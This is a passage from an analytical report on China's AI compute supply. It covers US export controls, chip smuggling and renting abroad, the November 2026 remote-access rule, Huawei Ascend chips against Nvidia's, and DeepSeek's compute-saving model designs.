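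US procedures also slowed shipments. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for testing before they could go to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). ArentFox Schiff warned exporters that the certifications they had to sign carried legal risk. In February, Kress said that the US government had approved small quantities but that Nvidia did not know whether China would let them in.

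Beijing seems to have rationed the chip rather than banned it. It kept the chip scarce enough to guarantee demand for Chinese products, but could still make exceptions for the companies most likely to build a leading model. It may also have wanted something to trade in negotiations with Washington. As a result, for a year the labs mostly could not buy the hundreds of thousands of good chips that would otherwise have been available to them. Those with enough money could still rent chips abroad, which Beijing had objected to less.

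### Illegal imports

Courts have confirmed only a tiny part of the smuggling that Zakaria and Epoch AI estimate. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that they had exported or tried to export. At normal prices that is roughly 5,000 chips, or about 1 per cent of the number Zakaria and Epoch AI estimate. Prosecutors allege that the case against people at Supermicro involves about 16 times as much money.

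In July 2025 the Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to China in the three months after Washington stopped H20 sales. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion column about Jensen Huang's testimony to Congress on 1 December, puts the value of restricted chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the price of a rack of GB300s, $10 billion would buy about 450,000 H100-equivalents. This matches Zakaria's estimate, probably by luck, since older chips provide less compute for the money and smugglers charge extra, but the match does show that the column's figure is not absurd.

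Much of the testimony concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China. On 24 November, Washington added Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that diversion had taken place. One of the six, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If those chips never left Johor, Alibaba was renting them, which was legal at the time. Chips that journalists describe as having ended up "with"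 a Chinese company may therefore have been rented, and anyone who adds up press reports of smuggling risks counting them twice, as both smuggled and rented.

There is even less evidence about which labs use smuggled chips, and most of it concerns DeepSeek. In February 2026 an anonymous senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which nobody could legally sell to China, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not say how the government knew. The Information had reported something similar two months earlier, and Nvidia said then that it had seen no evidence for it.

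According to leaked minutes quoted in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that his company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said this was why bigger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, and why Huawei had allocated DeepSeek only 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to those companies. DeepSeek was buying from Huawei mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry, he said.

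The minutes are probably genuine, since Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round. But the phrase is a translation, and Liang did not say whether the chips failed to comply with American export law or only with Beijing's advice not to buy Nvidia. American law is more likely, because by Liang's account most of DeepSeek's 20,000 or so H-series chips arrived between late March and late May 2026, and no licensed H200s had reached China by April. Some could be H20s or older chips resold by another Chinese company, but it is hard to account for all of them that way.

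Taken at face value, the remark also suggests that some companies can take more risk than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance could lose much more from US penalties than DeepSeek could, because they have foreign customers, foreign shareholders and cloud businesses abroad.

### Why training moved abroad

Chinese labs could legally rent chips abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau was then thinking of ordinary cloud services. Nobody had yet built a data centre abroad so that a company could use chips it was forbidden to import.

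Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell the chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, after exporters had become unsure, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). So Chinese labs rented chips from companies with no Chinese parent. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was arranging to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia owned by Aolani Cloud. Those chips alone would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly four times what Liang said DeepSeek had.

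Training works well in a distant data centre because the lab copies its data there once and the run then lasts for weeks. A signal delay of a few hundredths of a second between Beijing and Johor hardly matters. Serving Chinese users from abroad is harder, because every answer has to travel back to China and Chinese law restricts sending personal data out of the country. Many companies therefore train abroad and serve Chinese users from within China. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in South-East Asia, and that the practice had grown steadily since the US stopped H20 sales in April. DeepSeek, which had a stock of Nvidia chips, was an exception and still trained in China.

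South-East Asia had land, electricity and good network connections to China, and exporters did not need a licence to send chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though American cloud companies account for much of it.

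The rented chips seem to have mattered a great deal for at least one leading model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in its development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news item on delays at Chinese labs.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau released its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, an unusual thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order changed the government's term.)

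The rule controls the delivery of hardware but does not forbid renting it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives a Chinese company a significant volume of computing power, directly or through others. The requirement also covers customers whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and those from Macau and the other countries under US arms embargoes. In US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by not asking. A data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point.

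A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Bureau has used since 2022. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 units each, or about 330 B200s, at 36,000 each. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one over a network. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

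A lab can do useful work below that limit. With 750 H100s, it could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months and could run small experiments all year. But the frontier-scale training run that Liang described to his investors would take 750 H100s about 25 years. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be more than a hundred times the limit.

The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people, which it says don't pose the same threat to national security. This spares a large part of what ByteDance and Chinese online retailers do abroad. It is also difficult for the Bureau to determine whether chips are being used for an exempt purpose, because the same chips can rank videos and, hours later, train a language model.

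Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording reflects the Bureau's weak legal position on chips that are already in place. Many of them arrived when no licence was necessary, and Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable. An operator that ignores the deadline may have a decent case in court, but it will need Nvidia's next generation of chips in a year or two, and the Bureau can stop it from getting them.

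Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or owned by one. The Bureau chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on the chips their companies can buy.

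How far the rule cuts off Chinese labs will depend on decisions the Bureau has yet to make. It will review applications to supply Chinese customers case by case instead of presuming denial, so it could let much of the renting continue. But its stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which suggests it may not approve many applications. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold, among other points.

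### Which models are late, and which might be

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the fullest account of what this means for the labs. The Reuters story, dated 26 November, relies on anonymous people familiar with the matter and covers Z.ai and Moonshot, whose situations differ.

Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. The model has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as its predecessor. One of the two said the delay was partly due to OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The November rule is unlikely to have caused the missed date, because it took effect more than halfway through the month, but it might add to the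 delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, and the same person said the new restrictions could push this into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This forecast comes from a single source, but it implies that Z.ai was counting on chips abroad despite being on the Entity List.

Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. It had released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, three days before the story appeared. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

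Moonshot has not missed any reported release date. It has been releasing a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. The delay would be shorter if even one of Moonshot's suppliers got a licence or kept serving it past February. People close to a Chinese lab also have some reason to exaggerate the harm while the Bureau is still taking comments, although a company competing for customers and investors gains little from saying publicly that its next product will be late.

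Two larger companies have made public statements, which are easier to check. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent said in November that its next AI model would be delayed and development would slow, while Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. In a television interview, Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributed both companies' slowdowns to the US chip controls. She was probably right about the general shortage, but companies that plan equipment purchases a year or more ahead would have felt the effects of what happened in 2025 before those of a rule a few days old.

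### Data centres look for other customers

Malaysia's government said on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, that data centres there would have to comply. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed, the trade ministry directed that operators be told not to host the seven listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry said Malaysia would not let itself be used to get round export controls.

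Malaysia has good reason to cooperate. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, some 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion), and the United States was its largest foreign investor. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that investors had not left but had become more selective, and that projects with mostly Chinese customers could have trouble finding finance. A man in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, guessed that up to half of the future capacity that companies have signed for in South-East Asia might never be built, because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. Other people in the industry expect data centres with a broader range of customers to avoid the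 worst effects.

Some operators have begun approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones, The Business Times reports. The rule encourages this, since chips bound for an American company's use in Malaysia don't need the new country licence. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. This suggests that some Chinese demand has gone and that other customers are taking up most of the capacity. If those customers sign multi-year contracts, as tenants of large data centres usually do, Chinese labs could find little left to rent even where the Bureau grants a licence.

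## Can Chinese-made chips replace Nvidia's?

Chinese chips can already replace Nvidia's for running AI models, at a higher price. They are a much poorer substitute for training. Meituan has trained a large model on Chinese chips, but it used more than 50,000 of them for a run of modest size, and the leading labs appear to keep their main training runs on Nvidia hardware. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, also cannot produce nearly enough chips, mainly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory.

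### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. Huawei began mass-producing the 950PR at the start of 2026 and scheduled the 950DT, which has much faster memory, for the end of the year. The figures below come mostly from Epoch AI (2026), and the link speeds are totals for both directions.

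| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links between chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about 5,000 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | 128 | 3,200 | about 800 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 128 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

The 910C has no circuits for 8-bit decimal numbers, which DeepSeek uses in training, so its 8-bit figure is for whole numbers. The 950 handles both 8-bit and 4-bit decimals. At 8 bits, it is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a fifth as fast as a GB300. At 4 bits, which suits inference, the GB300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950.

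The 950 is slower than the chip it replaces, the 910C. By the US government's measure, its total processing performance is 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, compared with about 12,000 for the 910C. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours strict controls, took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China (McGuire (2025), in *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Epoch AI offers a more charitable explanation, based on the size of the silicon. The 910C contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and Huawei shrank its two pieces to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller piece is less likely to contain a defect. Both explanations attribute the lower performance to the same weakness in Chinese manufacturing.

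Huawei is more competitive in connecting chips. Nvidia links 72 GB300s in a rack so that they can all exchange data at full speed, but data moves between racks at a ninth of that speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips in the same way, but with slower links. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, shown in Shanghai in July 2026, is designed to connect 8,192 of the newer chips.

At that size Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a block and eight blocks in the system. Data travelling between distant chips must cross shared links that may be congested, so engineers have to place the parts of a model that communicate most on neighbouring chips. The 2,000 gigabytes a second in the table is how fast a 950 can exchange data with the network as a whole. Huawei has not published figures showing how well the full system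 performs with these shared links.

### How many Ascends does it take to replace a GB300?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told his investors in May that four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip. The analyst Ryan Cunningham tested that claim in July against specifications, technical papers and published results. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, found that the ratio depends on the job:

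| What a lab needs | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

The gap is smaller for inference because inference speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, which is also why the H20 was good at it. A 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of a GB300. Arithmetic speed still matters when a server answers many users at once, so the overall gap is more than twofold. In Cunningham's model, it is about threefold.

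Arithmetic speed matters more in training, where the GB300 starts with a five-to-one advantage. Huawei has reported using about 30 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed in a training run on some 6,000 Ascends. Cunningham assumes that a very large Chinese cluster makes progress between 40 and 75 per cent of the time, with the rest lost to failures, restarts and delays. If an Nvidia cluster uses 40 per cent of its theoretical speed and makes progress 90 per cent of the time, Nvidia's advantage is 5 × (40 ÷ 30) × (90 ÷ 75) = 8 when Huawei's cluster makes progress 75 per cent of the time, and 15 when it does so 40 per cent of the time. Cunningham's range is near the end more favourable to Huawei.

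All three ratios are modelled estimates. The 950DT was still months from its scheduled release when Cunningham made them, and the one large test he cites for the GB300 used software tuned for Nvidia and shorter prompts than real users send.

Liang's ratio of four Ascend 950s to one GB300 is reasonable for inference. But he also used it for training when he told investors that a frontier-scale run would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. By Cunningham's estimate, the run would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascend 950s.

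Huawei's chips also cost more for the same work. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's equivalent, so four Ascends would cost twice as much as the chip they replace. They become obsolete sooner, too. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of the meeting, Liang would write off Nvidia's chips over five years and Huawei's over three at most, because Huawei's would use too much electricity after that. On those assumptions, the four Huawei chips would cost about $27,000 a year and the Nvidia chip $8,000.

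### DeepSeek: inference yes, pre-training unproven

The best-known attempt to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next reasoning model, R2, on them after Chinese officials encouraged it to. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia for training. The newspaper's anonymous sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and poor software. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also attributed a delay in DeepSeek's next model to Huawei's chips.

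DeepSeek kept working with Chinese chipmakers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that the company chose a number format for its V3.1 model for the next generation of Chinese chips. A later version, V3.2-Exp, could run on chips from Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon on the day it came out.

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said that it had optimised the model for Ascend, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would run it. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascends for some of the training. Here is what is known about each stage:

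- **Inference.** Both companies have publicly linked V4 to Huawei's hardware.
- **Post-training.** DeepSeek may well have used Ascends, since in reinforcement learning most of the computing goes into generating trial answers, which is a form of inference. Neither company has confirmed it.
- **Pre-training.** There is no public evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for this stage, which takes the most arithmetic.

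Post-training V4 on Ascend chips is possible. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a project that did this with V4-Flash, the smaller version of the model, on the older 910C.

A month after V4's release, Liang said Huawei had allocated about 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek. Because of that timing, the figure is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained V4, but it helps in estimating what the company could do next. Cunningham estimates that the chips could process 11 to 17 trillion word pieces a day if most requests went to V4-Flash, or 3 to 5 trillion with the larger V4-Pro. He estimates DeepSeek's paid demand at 3 to 10 trillion a day. The chips could therefore serve most of DeepSeek's paying customers and, when demand was low, handle much of its post-training.

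For frontier training, the same 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. That is still about twice the computing power of the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3, so in theory DeepSeek could pre-train a model of V3's size entirely on Huawei chips. Its experience with R2 suggests that keeping a training run going is harder than getting enough computing power.

### LongCat 2.0: a large model on Chinese chips

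Meituan, the food-delivery company, seems to have managed that. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of only about 48 billion for each word piece, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion word pieces. At six operations per active parameter for each word piece, the training run required about

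6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

This figure is rough because it leaves out some of the work, such as comparing each word piece with the ones before it. If the model had used all its parameters for every word piece, the total would have been 33 times as high. The frontier-scale run that Liang described to his investors would take about 24 times as much computing as LongCat's.

Meituan did not name the chip, but it said that memory was the main bottleneck and that each chip had less than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks it was most likely the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a similar chip from another Chinese company. On that assumption, he estimates that the final run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Fewer than 9,000 H100s, running without interruption at 40 per cent of their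 16-bit speed, could have done the same work in the same time.

According to Meituan, its engineers never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and discard later work, and the model's error rate never jumped so badly that it couldn't recover. If this is true, Chinese engineers can now run a very large cluster of Chinese chips reliably enough to train a model on it. The details Meituan published are consistent with one another, but outsiders cannot check the claim because the company has not published how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of the chips' theoretical speed it achieved.

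Independent tests place LongCat 2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and well below the leading systems. Meituan's data and methods may explain this as much as its chips do. The training run is also a limited test of the hardware, because it was smaller than what the best Chinese labs now need. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters as LongCat 2.0. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on how well the cluster ran. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would take about five days.

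The final training run may also account for only a fifth of the computing used to develop a new model, because researchers first test designs and data on smaller models. Cunningham estimates that a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year to build its own K3 on Chinese hardware.

### Z.ai's models

Z.ai has the strongest reason to change suppliers because it is on the US Entity List and can't buy American chips without a licence. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator, and said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's chips and software. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as LongCat 2.0.

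Less is known about Z.ai's language models. Paul Triolo, who visited the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, wrote that Z.ai had trained "a version of GLM-5.2" on Huawei's Ascend chips (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). That could mean anything from a full pre-training run to further training of a finished model. Triolo expects Z.ai to rent Huawei chips and adapt selected models to run on both Huawei and Nvidia hardware. The company still seems to rely on Nvidia chips abroad for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

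Other Chinese companies have used domestic chips for part of a model's training. Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips, and Baidu continued the pre-training of a model on more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun accelerators, according to Hugging Face.

### The work of moving from CUDA

Moving to Huawei's chips also takes engineers' time away from improving the models. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA. Researchers usually write in a more convenient system such as PyTorch, which translates each step into kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip. Nvidia and outside developers have spent nearly two decades writing and tuning kernels for CUDA. Huawei first released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, and it is much less mature.

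A lab moving a model to Huawei's Ascend chips must first check which of the model's operations already have a good kernel in Huawei's CANN software. Common operations usually do, but a lab that has invented its own way of processing text, as DeepSeek has, must write new kernels and fit them to the sizes and speeds of the chip's memories. The lab's engineers then replace Nvidia's software for exchanging data between chips with Huawei's and divide the model among the chips again. They also check that the results match, because small rounding differences can add up over billions of steps and ruin a training run.

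*SLAI T-Rex* reports that much of this work was necessary for V4. The engineers recorded where the chips spent their time while training V4-Pro and rewrote the slowest kernels, including those that compute which earlier words matter. They then checked that training was stable on V4-Flash. They had to finish all this before they could start teaching the model anything new.

Engineers who spent 2025 tuning kernels for Huawei's Ascend 910C will probably have to rewrite some of them for the next chip, the 950. Earlier Ascends apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and the programmer has to arrange the data in rows. In Nvidia's CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for a single item and the chip runs thousands of copies at once. Huawei added support for CUDA's style to the 950, which should make it easier to adapt Nvidia software.

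Breakdowns are another problem, because all the chips in a training run wait for the slowest, and one faulty machine can hold up thousands. If each chip failed only once in five years, a cluster of 50,000 would still have about 27 failures a day. A lab that needs eight Ascends for every GB300 would have eight times as many failures even if Huawei's chips were as reliable as Nvidia's. Engineers limit the damage by regularly saving the state of the model and restarting from the last good copy, but saving and restarting take time. Huawei has said it cut daily training failures by 70 per cent, but did not say how many there were before.

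Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended the Shanghai conference, reported that people at Chinese labs count this engineering time as part of the burden of the controls. One called Huawei's chips "less than H100". Triolo thinks Moonshot would keep pre-training its flagship models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as long as it could get thousands of them, because its researchers get more done with them. If it had to switch to Chinese chips, he expects it would move inference first, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and pre-training last.

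### Liang's case that CUDA's advantage is fading

Liang told investors that this software barrier is falling quickly, and that within a year people would see that Chinese chips have no software problem at all. Institutions that invested in DeepSeek confirmed to a Chinese newspaper that the record of the meeting is authentic (李 and 温, 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). But the record was transcribed from a recording by software, and it carries a warning that some names and numbers may be wrong (姚, 2026, *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*).

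According to 凤凰网科技, Liang gave three reasons. First, AI can now write code, so a company can use it to build the software that Huawei lacks. Second, new programming languages such as TileLang, which came out of Peking University, let engineers write kernels more simply, and Liang believes they could quickly recreate all of Nvidia's kernels. Third, chips for computing used to be a smaller business than graphics cards for games, and Nvidia developed the two together. Now that computing is the larger business, Liang sees no reason to tie them together. He presumably meant that a company without a games business can now afford to compete.

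The first reason is the strongest, because AI is well suited to rewriting kernels. A program can automatically compare the new kernel's results and speed with those of the old one. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI developed for both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The Ascend versions trained models with 130 million and one billion parameters, far smaller than any leading model. Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September that fast-moving AI might weaken advantages such as CUDA's (Zhou (2026), in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia*), though Huawei has a commercial interest in customers believing this.

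There are good reasons to doubt Liang's timetable. Many of the faults that stop a large training run appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together for weeks, so AI cannot find them by testing kernels one at a time. Nvidia's engineers can also use AI to write software. Liang's purchases suggest some caution too. He told the same investors that spending their money on Nvidia cards was better than leaving it in the bank, and that he was buying Ascends mainly to help Huawei improve its software.

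That help could be valuable. CUDA improved partly because leading labs kept pushing Nvidia's chips to their limits and reporting problems. Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, and those that publish their models have less to hide from a supplier. Epoch AI thinks CANN could plausibly catch up this way but is still years behind. Liang may be right about the software's direction but too optimistic about the timing. By his own account, though, the bigger problem is that Huawei cannot make enough chips.

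### Why memory limits production

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory by stacking thin memory chips and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began producing it in quantity only in 2026.

Until then Huawei depended on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, including seven million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of US restrictions in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Huawei had also used a front company to obtain more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in breach of US rules. It made roughly 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, largely from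 these stocks.

In September 2025 Patel and his colleagues predicted that production would fall in 2026 as the foreign memory ran out, because Chinese factories could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 430,000 |
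| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

The prediction about Chinese memory was close to right, but Patel and his colleagues did not foresee that Huawei would build half its chips without high-bandwidth memory. The 950PR's memory is much like that in phones and laptops, and half as fast as an H100's. That is fast enough for reading a user's prompt, because the chip can process many words at once each time it fetches the parameters, but it is slow for writing the answer word by word. The table also shows that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of the 950DTs in 2026, while a frontier-scale training run would need 400,000 or more on Cunningham's ratios.

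### How far behind will Huawei be in 2030?

Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's output for 2026 is 23 million, so Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much computing power. A year earlier, McGuire calculated that Huawei's output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even if its production were double the highest public estimates. Under more ordinary assumptions, the 2027 figure would be 1 per cent.

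These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, which supplies most of the world. Chinese labs are affected more by how much computing power Huawei produces than by its size relative to Nvidia, and 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year would nearly double the stock of Chinese-made computing power that Aqib Zakaria estimated for the end of 2025. Other Chinese companies add to this supply, including Cambricon, which shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, by Cunningham's estimate. But chips from different makers use different software and different links between chips, so a lab can hardly combine them for one large training run. It can use the other companies' chips for experiments and for answering users, and save its Huawei Ascend chips for training.

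Chinese AI chip production over the next few years depends first on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects that once the stock of foreign memory is gone, Chinese factories will supply enough for Huawei to make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times that much memory through smuggling, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

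By then the chips themselves will be a growing part of the problem. US and allied controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC can. Huawei plans to make up for this by putting more silicon in each package, and aims to double the speed of its chips with each of the next two generations. Its Ascend 970, due at the end of 2028, would then come close to the B200 that Nvidia released in late 2024. Huawei also wants to stack layers of processor circuits, but does not plan to do this with an Ascend before 2030. Nvidia expects to do something similar in 2028, with denser circuits.

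Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic case for 2030, in which China expands its memory production much faster than most analysts expect. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That output would be at least four times the computing power all Chinese companies together had at the end of 2025, including the chips they rented abroad.

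## How have labs designed models to need less compute?

Chinese labs save compute mainly by building models that use only a few per cent of their parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). They also use numbers with fewer bits in calculations and store less data about the text a model has already processed. DeepSeek combined all three techniques in V3, which it released in December 2024 and reported training on 2,048 H800 chips for $5.6 million. Export controls explain part of this engineering, but American and European companies use many of the same techniques and can copy others from the papers that Chinese labs publish.

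### More parameters, less arithmetic

A language model is a stack of layers, and each word piece passes through all of them. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier in the text, and a large block of parameters then processes the result. These blocks hold most of the model's parameters. Engineers build a mixture-of-experts model by dividing each block into many smaller ones, called experts, and sending each word piece to only a few of them.

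DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one word piece, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). All but the first three of its 61 layers contain 256 experts, plus one more that processes every word piece. Each of these layers represents a word piece as a list of 7,168 numbers and compares it with a list for each expert, which gives 256 scores. The layer then picks the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their results, weighted by score.

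DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion word pieces. At six operations per active parameter for each one, the run needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

If V3 had used all its parameters for every word piece, the total would have been 18 times as high. For the parameters it does use, the formula gives 222 billion operations per word piece, but this leaves out the work of comparing word pieces with one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, includes that work and gives a figure of about 250 billion. It gives 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many, for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every word piece. V3 was still the better model in DeepSeek's tests.

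The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. The model may need any expert for the next word piece, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay loaded. At one byte each, storing them takes nine H800s, not counting the memory needed to process users' requests.

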